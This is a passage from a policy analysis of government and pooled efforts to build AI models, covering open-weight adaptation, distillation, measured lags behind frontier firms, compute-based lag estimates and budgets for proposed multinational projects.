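### Many small projects or one large one

The main criticism of these projects, and of Europe's grants for single-language models, is that they split scarce computing time. European teams have partly accepted this criticism and moved to joint multilingual models such as EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM.

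Pooling resources has not yet produced a better model, and a joint project still needs one team that is good at training models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that the consortium's 22-billion-parameter base model scored lower on a common-sense test than Apertus, a Swiss 8-billion-parameter model, in 13 of 17 languages, mostly by about a point. The consortium published these figures itself and had no incentive to favor Apertus.

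Apertus and OpenEuroLLM together account for up to 19 million chip-hours, nearly seven times what DeepSeek used for V3. One competent team with all of that computing time could probably have built a much stronger model than either. It would still not have reached the frontier, since the largest company site could supply the same computing time in about 17 hours.

The builders of public models mostly say they are not trying to compete with frontier firms. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project co-lead Imanol Schlag says, "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." The project aims to provide a trustworthy base that others can adapt, and it gives students experience of training a large model, which few universities can offer. This is a good defence of Apertus as research, but it is less convincing for a ministry that wants its staff to use the model, because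 staff will compare it with the other models available to them. The project already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing time, and its community lead concedes that people argue about this.

*National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that by August South Korea's science ministry was considering allocating its chips to a single developer instead of several. The results of its AI contest are the best evidence against doing so. If the ministry had picked one developer in January, it would have picked LG, and Motif would not have been in the programme. LG led the first round by a wide margin but had the lowest index score of the four developers by August.

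The Korean government has decided to continue the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, and to start a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) that March, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Critics expect companies and ministries to drop the contest's models as soon as the new programme produces a better one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the contest had itself begun as an attempt to build a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

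Korea's new programme will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and spend 800 billion won on training data, and participating companies must match the state's investment, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. If each chip is equivalent to five H100s, the purchase would amount to about 50,000 H100s, nearly seven times what the three remaining teams share now and under 5 per cent of the largest company site. The new programme is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, whereas the first project was measured against the best models in the world.

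## Open-weight models as a short cut

A public team can download a strong open-weight model, adapt it and run it on its own machines instead of training one from scratch, as Singapore now does for SEA-LION. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on a general index. Apertus, which Swiss universities trained from scratch, was nearly three years behind when it was released. But open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are kept secret, and this approach works only while a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep releasing their models.

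### From download to national model

The team starts by choosing a model with an acceptable licence and a size it can run. Scaling01 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold the model. Smaller models are weaker. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

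If the model is weak in the national language, the team continues its general training on text in that language, mixed with other text to preserve the model's existing knowledge and skills. The team then trains the model on examples of the work it wants done, such as citizens' questions about building permits with replies that a caseworker has approved.

This step rarely requires changing every parameter. A common method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. The team adds to it the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and trains only those two, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original. The team can keep a separate pair for each task and swap between them.

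Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can add much more. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, wrote that its GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). But Z.ai has trained models for years and has a large stock of training tasks, so a new public team should expect smaller gains.

Adapting an open-weight model avoids the general training run, the failed runs before it and the work of collecting trillions of words. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. If an H100 sustains about a third of its top 16-bit speed, that is between 4 and 5 million chip-hours. Singapore's adaptation of Llama took less than a fiftieth as many chip-hours.

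A team that starts from an open-weight model still has to pay for staff, testing and the machines that serve users. It also doesn't learn how to train a large model, and it can't see what went into the one it has. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and none included the full recipe for the training data. Adapting DeepSeek V4 Pro to Khmer wouldn't add the abilities it lacks. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, it scored 41 per cent and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.

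### What distillation adds

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Asked for the capital of Australia, a strong model might give Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 8. These probabilities show which wrong answers are plausible, whereas a textbook gives only the right answer. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to reproduce its probabilities by reducing the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly.

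Owners of closed models don't normally give out the full probabilities. Followers instead collect a closed model's written answers and use them as training examples, or ask it to judge which of their own model's answers is better. Either way, they get good examples for much less than experts would charge to write them.

A distilled model mostly learns what its developer thought to ask about and what the teacher model would answer. Closed models often refuse to write attack code, for example, which may partly explain Kimi K3's results in joint tests by the British and American government institutes. UK AISI / CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by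 a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation contributed to K3.

scaling01 tried to find the effect in the scores. Since about autumn 2025, the Chinese developers' results on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than the American ones, although the American companies have more chips and data. Distillation would explain this, but so would the ease of following a known route, or heavy training on the kinds of task the index contains. scaling01 did not think much of the estimate either.

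In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects distillation to matter less over time. He argues that post-training now depends more on a model's own practice than on learning from the smartest available teacher. A follower therefore needs practice tasks and computing time, and a teacher's answers can't replace them.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed frontier on its capability index from January to May 2026. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score is 148 to 159, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

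The forum analysis that distinguished backward from forward lag used 17 separate tests instead of one index. It set thresholds at roughly every 5 per cent of each test's score and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one, which gave about 110 lags. It excluded a crossing if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold sooner. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

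Public test questions circulate on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training text. A developer can also write thousands of similar problems and train on those. Both are harder when outsiders have not seen the questions.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was level with American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own suite and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on three mathematics contests whose problems are public, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language it scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese rival, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results.

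Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese company often rent the open model from another host, and some hosts run it badly. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores. Poor hosting doesn't explain CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, though, because the agency ran the downloaded weights itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

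Later measurements fall in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two results from the autumn, one on hacking and one on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

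*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on a version of the Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

| Date | Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Months behind |
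|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best at the time | General index | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | 17-test analysis | Best at the time | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| Spring 2026 | 17-test analysis | Best at the time | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests, two of them not public | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General suite | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
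| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Best at the time | Furniture photographs | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 |

All of these lags are measured from public releases, so counting unreleased models would lengthen them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos. If Fable 5.1 was also released 114 days after training ended, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro the day it was ready, the three-month lag would be almost seven months. Moonshot must have needed some time too, so the true lag is probably between three and seven months.

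### Whether the gap is growing

The 17-test analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open developers catch up with each new generation of models in half the time they needed for the previous one. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how each team timed the same episode.

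o1-preview was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same lines, so the 17-test analysis stopped those clocks at 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues combined several tests into one score, on which R1 was still 12 points short. They waited for an updated R1 in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months. Their next figure is 4.8 months, the time until Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5. That is a big improvement on 8.5 months and no improvement at all on 4.3.

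The halving also depends on which model starts each generation. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open developers took six months to pass it. There have been only three generations, and the catch-up time in each is measured only against the first model. While other developers were catching up with Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models, about one every 51 days.

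A single index can also make the gap appear to be closing when broader measures show little change. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written in June 2026 by a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index to zero on that date. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. When the date arrived, Raschka measured a gap of three months. The evidence fits a steady lag of roughly four to eight months, depending on the test, better than either a widening gap or imminent parity.

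### Whether the supply will last

In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Mozilla reports that Chinese developers built seven of those eight. A public effort that builds on open-weight models therefore depends largely on decisions made in China.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not internet access to models running in China. A foreign ministry could therefore still rent a service that China can switch off, but might lose the more dependable option of downloading a copy, which China can't disable.

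The draft rules may turn out to be mild. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes outright bans only for narrow cases, such as models trained on sensitive national data, and quotes analysts who expect exports of restricted technology to continue under the rules. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

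The companies have reasons of their own to hold models back. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for putting a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the best open and closed ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one in an area passes easily. If it matches the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after documenting a safety margin. DeepSeek would therefore be least likely to release the weights of a model that closed the gap. Money is another reason. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers could charge cloud companies for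 hosting their models.

Chinese developers may also fall further behind. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including centres outside China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips.

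Frontier firms are also acting against distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly traced what it calls distillation attacks to Chinese companies, and OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1-preview, which leaves less to copy. These measures could slow the Chinese developers, though by less than the chip rule if Lambert is right about what happens in practice. They would also affect a public team. The leading companies' terms forbid using their models' answers to build competing models, and a ministry could hardly defend breaking a supplier's contract.

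Some governments do not want Chinese models. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan imposed a similar ban. The main worry was that users' data would reach China, which doesn't happen when a ministry runs the weights on its own servers. Other objections still apply, such as political slant in the answers or weak safeguards. A programme that requires domestic technology, like South Korea's, limits the use of open-weight models from any foreign country.

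If Chinese releases stopped tomorrow, governments would keep the copies they had and could switch to American open models, which are about three months further behind the frontier. Without new releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the unchanged model was 93 days behind by 3 December.

### Dependence and the stable floor

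Critics of the short cut argue that public efforts that rely on open-weight models will always lag behind, because they depend on what others publish and when, and their engineers never practise the hardest part of the work. Evidence from science is consistent with this. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) classified 104,226 papers by their funding and by how they used AI models. Publicly funded papers were more likely to use a model unchanged, while privately funded ones were more likely to modify or build on one.

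That is a correlation, and private funders may simply choose more technical projects. The evidence from China also weakens the argument, because China has the highest share of publicly funded papers in the study, and its scientists have kept building on models while researchers in other rich countries have done so less. DeepSeek and Moonshot learned a great deal by following, but they also trained their own base models.

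The reply is that a government may not need to do more than follow. One benefit of open weights, according to UK AISI, is that the provider can't change or withdraw them. Lambert has seen many users set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's report, only 17 per cent named poor model performance as a challenge with open models. Computing costs, security and maintenance all came up more often, and a better model would not fix those problems.

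Mozilla also estimates that the best open models reach a given length of task 4.4 months after the closed ones. At the time, open models could do tasks of about 7 hours and closed models tasks of about 12. Most of what a ministry would hand over, such as translating a letter or finding a record, takes a person minutes, so either model could do it. However, the 7- and 12-hour figures are for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, and an office that sends out decisions needs a much higher success rate. The tasks that either model can do reliably are much shorter, and the closed models' advantage may matter more there.

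The stable minimum of capability that open models provide is least adequate when a government faces adversaries. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. A government that uses only open models gets none of this time, because its defenders receive the new abilities on the same day as the attackers.

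## Estimating how far behind a public effort would run

A public team that adapts open-weight models stays within months of the frontier for as long as companies keep releasing them. A team that trained its own model would probably be further behind. The rough estimates below of how far behind are original calculations, not published forecasts, and readers can change the inputs. They start with how often similar projects have caught up.

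### How often comparable projects caught up

A base rate is the share of comparable past projects that succeeded. The comparable projects here are government-funded attempts to match or overtake the leading foreign companies. A project succeeded if the firms or institutes the government backed later equalled those companies in quality or market share.

Thirteen computing, search and cloud projects meet this definition: France's Plan Calcul, Japan's support for its mainframe makers, the Fifth Generation project, Alvey, Quaero, Theseus, the Information Grand Voyage, Jike, Panguso, ChinaSo, Sputnik, Andromède and Gaia-X. Only the Japanese mainframe makers succeeded. The count excludes America's Strategic Computing Initiative, because American firms already led. It also excludes projects that never aimed to match the leaders, such as Nubo and OpenWebSearch.EU.

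One success in 13 is 8 per cent, but a raw share is unreliable with so few cases. If Fujitsu had also failed, the share would be zero, though 13 failures wouldn't prove that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one to the successes and two to the cases, which gives (1 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 13 per cent. The rule treats every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely before looking at the evidence, so with no cases it gives 50 per cent.

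| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, search and cloud | 1 | 13 | 13% |
| The same, with closely related projects merged | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| Computing, search and cloud, plus chips and airliners | 5 | 18 | 30% |
| All 18, if success had to come within ten years | 1 or 2 | 18 | 10–15% |

Including other industries more than doubles the estimate, to 30 per cent. They add four successes (SEMATECH, Japan's chip consortium, TSMC and Airbus) and one failure, Europe's JESSI. That estimate is probably too high, because TSMC and Airbus are well known for having succeeded, while few people remember the state-backed chip and aircraft makers that closed.

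Failures can be famous too, as Quaero is, so the computing list may miss some quiet successes. Its cases also aren't independent. Jike, Panguso and ChinaSo shared a government backer and a rival, Baidu, so they are closer to one failure than three. Merging them, and merging Quaero with Theseus, gives an estimate of 17 per cent. The small number of cases matters more than these choices. Even if the 13 were a fair sample of independent projects, Laplace's assumption would leave a 90 per cent range of about 3 to 30 per cent.

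Speed is a bigger problem for AI. Fujitsu needed about 20 years to pass IBM in Japan, TSMC about 30 to reach the front of its industry, and Airbus 34 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. Only SEMATECH, whose members had recently led the world, and perhaps the Japanese chip consortium succeeded within ten years. A reasonable starting estimate is that a new public effort has about a one in ten chance of matching the frontier. We can't tell from this base rate how far behind the unsuccessful efforts would be.

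### Turning computing power into years

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on the computing power that went into training it. The frontier's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the public effort's grows by a factor *h*, and the frontier starts with *R* times as much. After *t* years the public effort has multiplied its compute by *h* to the power *t*. The lag *L* is the time since the frontier had that same amount, so

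*R* × *g*^(*t* − *L*) = *h*^*t*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L* = [ln *R* + *t* × ln(*g*/*h*)] / ln *g*

If the frontier starts with 20 times the computing power of a public effort and grows fivefold a year, the public effort starts ln 20 / ln 5, or 1.9, years behind, the time twentyfold growth takes at that rate. If it never buys more computing power (*h* = 1), it falls another year behind every year. If it doubles its computing power annually (*h* = 2), the lag still grows by 0.57 years each year.

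Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which gives a current value for *g*. The best available stand-in for *R* is the ratio of 46 between the Colossus 2 site and JUPITER, assuming both owners devoted the same share of their machines to one model. These values give a starting lag of 2.4 years. The same Epoch AI page rates Colossus 2 higher, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would make the ratio 62 and the lag 2.6 years. Even large errors in *R* change the lag only slightly because the formula uses the logarithm of *R*.

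The growth of public computing power matters more. The table keeps *R* at 46 and *g* at 5.

| Yearly growth of public compute | Lag now | Lag after five years | Time to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 7.4 years | Never |
| 1.8-fold, as public supercomputers managed from 2019 to 2025 | 2.4 years | 5.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 3.3-fold, the recent pace of the largest company site | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |
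| 5-fold, the pace of frontier training | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |

The last column is the forward lag. At the pace governments have actually kept, it is 6.5 years.

Growth in frontier training compute may slow. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to roughly 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also notes that the top laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Once they use a much larger share of that supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

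Slower growth at the frontier would not shorten the lag soon. A public effort that increased its computing power 1.8-fold a year would need 6.5 years to reach the frontier's current level, so its lag after five years would be 5.6 years however fast the frontier grew in the meantime. But the frontier would by then have about 240 times as much computing power as the public effort if it had grown 2.5-fold a year, and about 7,600 times as much if it had grown fivefold. The lag in years is therefore a poor guide to how much worse the public model would be.

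### Better methods and who learns them

The formula fits one measured lag well and another badly. When the Swiss team released Apertus, the largest company site had about 75 times as many chips as the team had used. The formula gives a lag of 2.7 years, close to the 2.8 years measured on general knowledge questions, though one match could easily be luck. In South Korea, the state gave each team the equivalent of about 1,900 H100s in the first half of 2026. That makes *R* nearly 580 and the predicted lag almost four years, but the best teams were about eight months behind.

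The Korean companies also had their own chips, but even ten times the computing power would cut the predicted lag by only 1.4 years. Most of the remaining difference must come from knowledge, including published methods, other companies' open models and engineers' experience training large models.

Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who study the economics of AI computing, distinguish the access effect, which lets more people reach an existing capability, from the performance effect, which lets the leader reach a new one. If a new method cuts the necessary compute to a third, a model that cost $300 million to train now costs $100 million, and a ministry that couldn't afford it last year can afford it now. A leader that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $3 billion,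 and is still the first to reach new capabilities.

The formula can include this. Let *a* be the factor by which methods cut the necessary compute each year, and let *d* be the number of years that the follower takes to learn each method. The lag becomes

*L* = [ln *R* + *t* × ln(*g*/*h*) + *d* × ln *a*] / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

If methods improve threefold a year (an illustrative figure) and the follower learns them at once, JUPITER's starting lag falls from 2.4 years to 1.4. The ratio of resources is the same, but the frontier now takes less time to advance by that ratio. If the follower instead learns every method a year late, its lag grows by about five months.

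Secrecy lengthens *d*. If the follower learned nothing new from the leader and made no discoveries of its own, *d* would grow by a year every year, and the lag would grow by five more months a year than it otherwise would. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on whether allied countries could build their own frontier model, argues that this could happen. Methods now spread largely because researchers change employers, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Frontier firms are dividing their staff into closed groups, so each departing researcher knows less. If a government also restricts the best models to itself and a few favoured buyers, followers can't distil them or even see what they can do.

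Leicht's mechanism is plausible, but measurements do not yet show it. Open-weight developers, who depend on learning from the leaders, stayed roughly four to eight months behind them through 2026.

### The floor set by open-weight models

A public team can use its own model or adapt the best open-weight model, so its effective lag is the shorter of the lags from these two options. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind the frontier and adaptation takes three months, adapting one would leave the team seven to eleven months behind. A team with all of JUPITER would be 1.4 to 2.4 years behind with its own model, so it would do better to adapt an open-weight one.

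In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will last. They expect security agencies in the leading countries to press for an end to open releases once the models approach dangerous capabilities. They also warn that some licences restrict military use, and that the whole economy would be less efficient if firms used weaker models.

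If all releases stopped today, the existing copies would start about six months behind the frontier and fall another year behind every year. A home-grown model would start further behind but lose ground more slowly if public computing power kept growing 1.8-fold a year. It would overtake the old copies after about 18 months if its builders learned every frontier method immediately, and after about five years if only computing power mattered. These estimates understate the value of the copies, because a team could keep training them. A government would therefore have some time to react, but only if it already employed people who could train a large model.

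### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far use the same rate of improvement in methods for leaders and followers. That would be wrong if frontier firms' own models did much of the research. Suppose AI agents inside a frontier firm raised its improvement in methods from threefold to ninefold a year, while a public team stayed at threefold. Counting methods and chips together, the leader's advantage would grow about eightfold a year instead of nearly threefold. The lag in years would barely reflect this, because it can't grow by more than one year per year, but a two-year lag would mean a much larger gap in capability.

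Leicht thinks this process has begun. He says AI agents already write and run most of the code in frontier laboratories, while people mainly supply ideas. Followers have to rent weaker versions of the same agents, and Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models to develop frontier language models. He concludes that a permanent follower could never keep up, because it would always have the second-best workforce.

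The best evidence against AI agents having greatly sped up research so far is that the frontier has advanced at a steady pace. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the top score on its capability index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If agents had made research much faster during 2026, the score should have risen faster. But the index covers only released models, so it would miss a jump inside a company. AI help could also have made up for research problems getting harder, which would keep the pace steady.

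The index rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models and faster after them, so one change of method can alter the pace. DeepSeek matched the first reasoning model on several tests within 4.3 months, partly because OpenAI was selling access to it. If a company kept a similar advance internal, followers would have much less to work from.

### Proposals for pooled projects

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which is the main argument for countries to share the cost. The proposals differ mostly in budget and in whether the United States would take part.

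Many proposals for public AI efforts take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries built together because none could afford its machines alone. An early version came from euRobotics, which wanted about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or nearly €17 billion a year, 12 times CERN's annual budget. A critique of Europe's AI moonshot on the website illuminem argued that its supporters had offered no cost-benefit analysis and that CERN, a modest institution, was a poor precedent.

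*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost of an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The first members would be EU and neighbouring states, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The plan cites DeepSeek as proof that the richest developer doesn't always win. The budget would have to cover in-house teams and outside researchers as well as chips. Even if none of it went on researchers, €35 billion would buy about 950,000 H100 equivalents at the cost per unit of computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

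Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, that could reach the frontier only together. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it measures potential recruits rather than available staff. Existing computing capacity would also fall short. In the data the proposal uses, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. If all 79,000 had worked as one machine, the basic formula would still have put them 1.6 years behind the combined American total.

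Belfield's allied partnership would include the United States and its companies, so it would absorb the frontier firms instead of catching up with them. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology, subcontracts and early deliveries according to what they paid. He considers CERN a weak comparison because physicists could share their results with rivals, while a frontier model would be a target for spies. He ranks an allied partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last for feasibility, and he notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

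Leicht proposes that the European Union, Canada and Australia, without the United States, fund a company run like a frontier firm. Government representatives would stay out of technical decisions. He estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, but says that only the order of magnitude is reliable.

| Item in Leicht's budget | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million recent Nvidia chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
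| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| About 3,000 staff, including stock that recruits would forfeit | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity supply and grid | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents | $3 billion |

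Most of the risk is political. Washington could refuse to license the chips, or offer one member of the coalition a private deal to leave. Leicht would have the coalition respond by threatening to withhold the Dutch lithography machines and other supplies that American chip production needs, though he admits this would be a very risky use of its best leverage. He also expects that no group of governments will pay.

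Another objection concerns staffing. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, criticising an American paper on public AI, called the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI staff "patently absurd". He thinks governments should work through contractors, as US supercomputing programmes have done successfully for decades. Leicht accepts the point about pay and budgets $5–8 million a year for each of about 150 senior researchers, but that would be very hard to defend in a parliament.

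Leicht rejects cheaper public efforts. He argues that if the United States cuts allies off, a second-place model won't protect them, and if it doesn't, they can buy the best one. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it risks becoming "a case for doing nothing". Leicht also doesn't account for how brief the American government's cut-off was in June 2026. A hospital or ministry that lost its supplier for a few weeks would have been glad to have a model eight months old, and an adapted open-weight model would have been good enough.

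### Three cases

Estimating how far each proposal would lag behind frontier firms makes the choice between them look different. The comparison date is January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents.

The national case is Britain, where SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion. If all of that went to one cluster, it would buy about 35,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle's price, or 53,000 if chip performance per dollar improved for another year at the rate Epoch AI reports. The European case is one gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each equivalent to five H100s. The pooled case is Leicht's project, assuming it started in early 2027 and received a quarter of its chips in the first year. The last column uses the longer formula and assumes that methods improve threefold a year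 and reach the follower a year late.

| Case | H100 equivalents | Hyperion's advantage | Lag from computing power alone | Lag with borrowed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British plan | 53,000 | 70 times | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| One EU gigafactory | 500,000 | 7 times | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Pooled project | 1.9 million | 2 times | 5 months | 8 months |

Adapting an open-weight model would leave any of these public efforts seven to eleven months behind frontier firms. For the British plan, that is clearly better than training its own model, and for a gigafactory it is slightly better. Only the pooled project might do better with its own model, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

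British technology executives want a £20 billion programme and warn that the country risks losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). If all £20 billion went on one cluster by January 2028, the lag would be about ten months. That is no shorter than adaptation would achieve, and the cluster would cost 18 times as much as the government's plan.

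Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, has suggested a more modest project, a medium-sized British model. Computing power wouldn't hold it back, because in about a week the cluster in the table could supply all the chip-hours that went into Apertus. The team's skill and data would decide the result, as they did in South Korea, and the model would have to be more useful than a larger open-weight one that anyone can download.

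The European estimate depends on when the gigafactories open. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028, and each half-year of delay could add as much as six months to the lag. The Commission expects to choose the consortia in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). That would leave roughly 18 months for construction, while companies take about two years to build gigawatt sites, which are larger than the planned gigafactories.

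A public effort would also lose ground after its first chips arrived. A gigafactory that bought no more chips would fall another year behind every year. The pooled project would grow about 1.6-fold a year as it received the rest of its chips over the following three years. By early 2031 it would be 2.2 to 2.6 years behind, depending on whether the frontier was growing 2.5-fold or fivefold a year. On these figures, Leicht's $500 billion would get the project close to the frontier for a while, but staying there would take steadily larger sums or a great deal of revenue.

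### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the companies' growth and place the public projects' opening dates too early. Both errors make the estimated lag too short.

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. New Carlisle, which was running by late 2026, cost an estimated $35 billion. That figure includes buildings and power, so it isn't quite comparable to the projections, but even two-thirds of it would exceed the projection for 2028.

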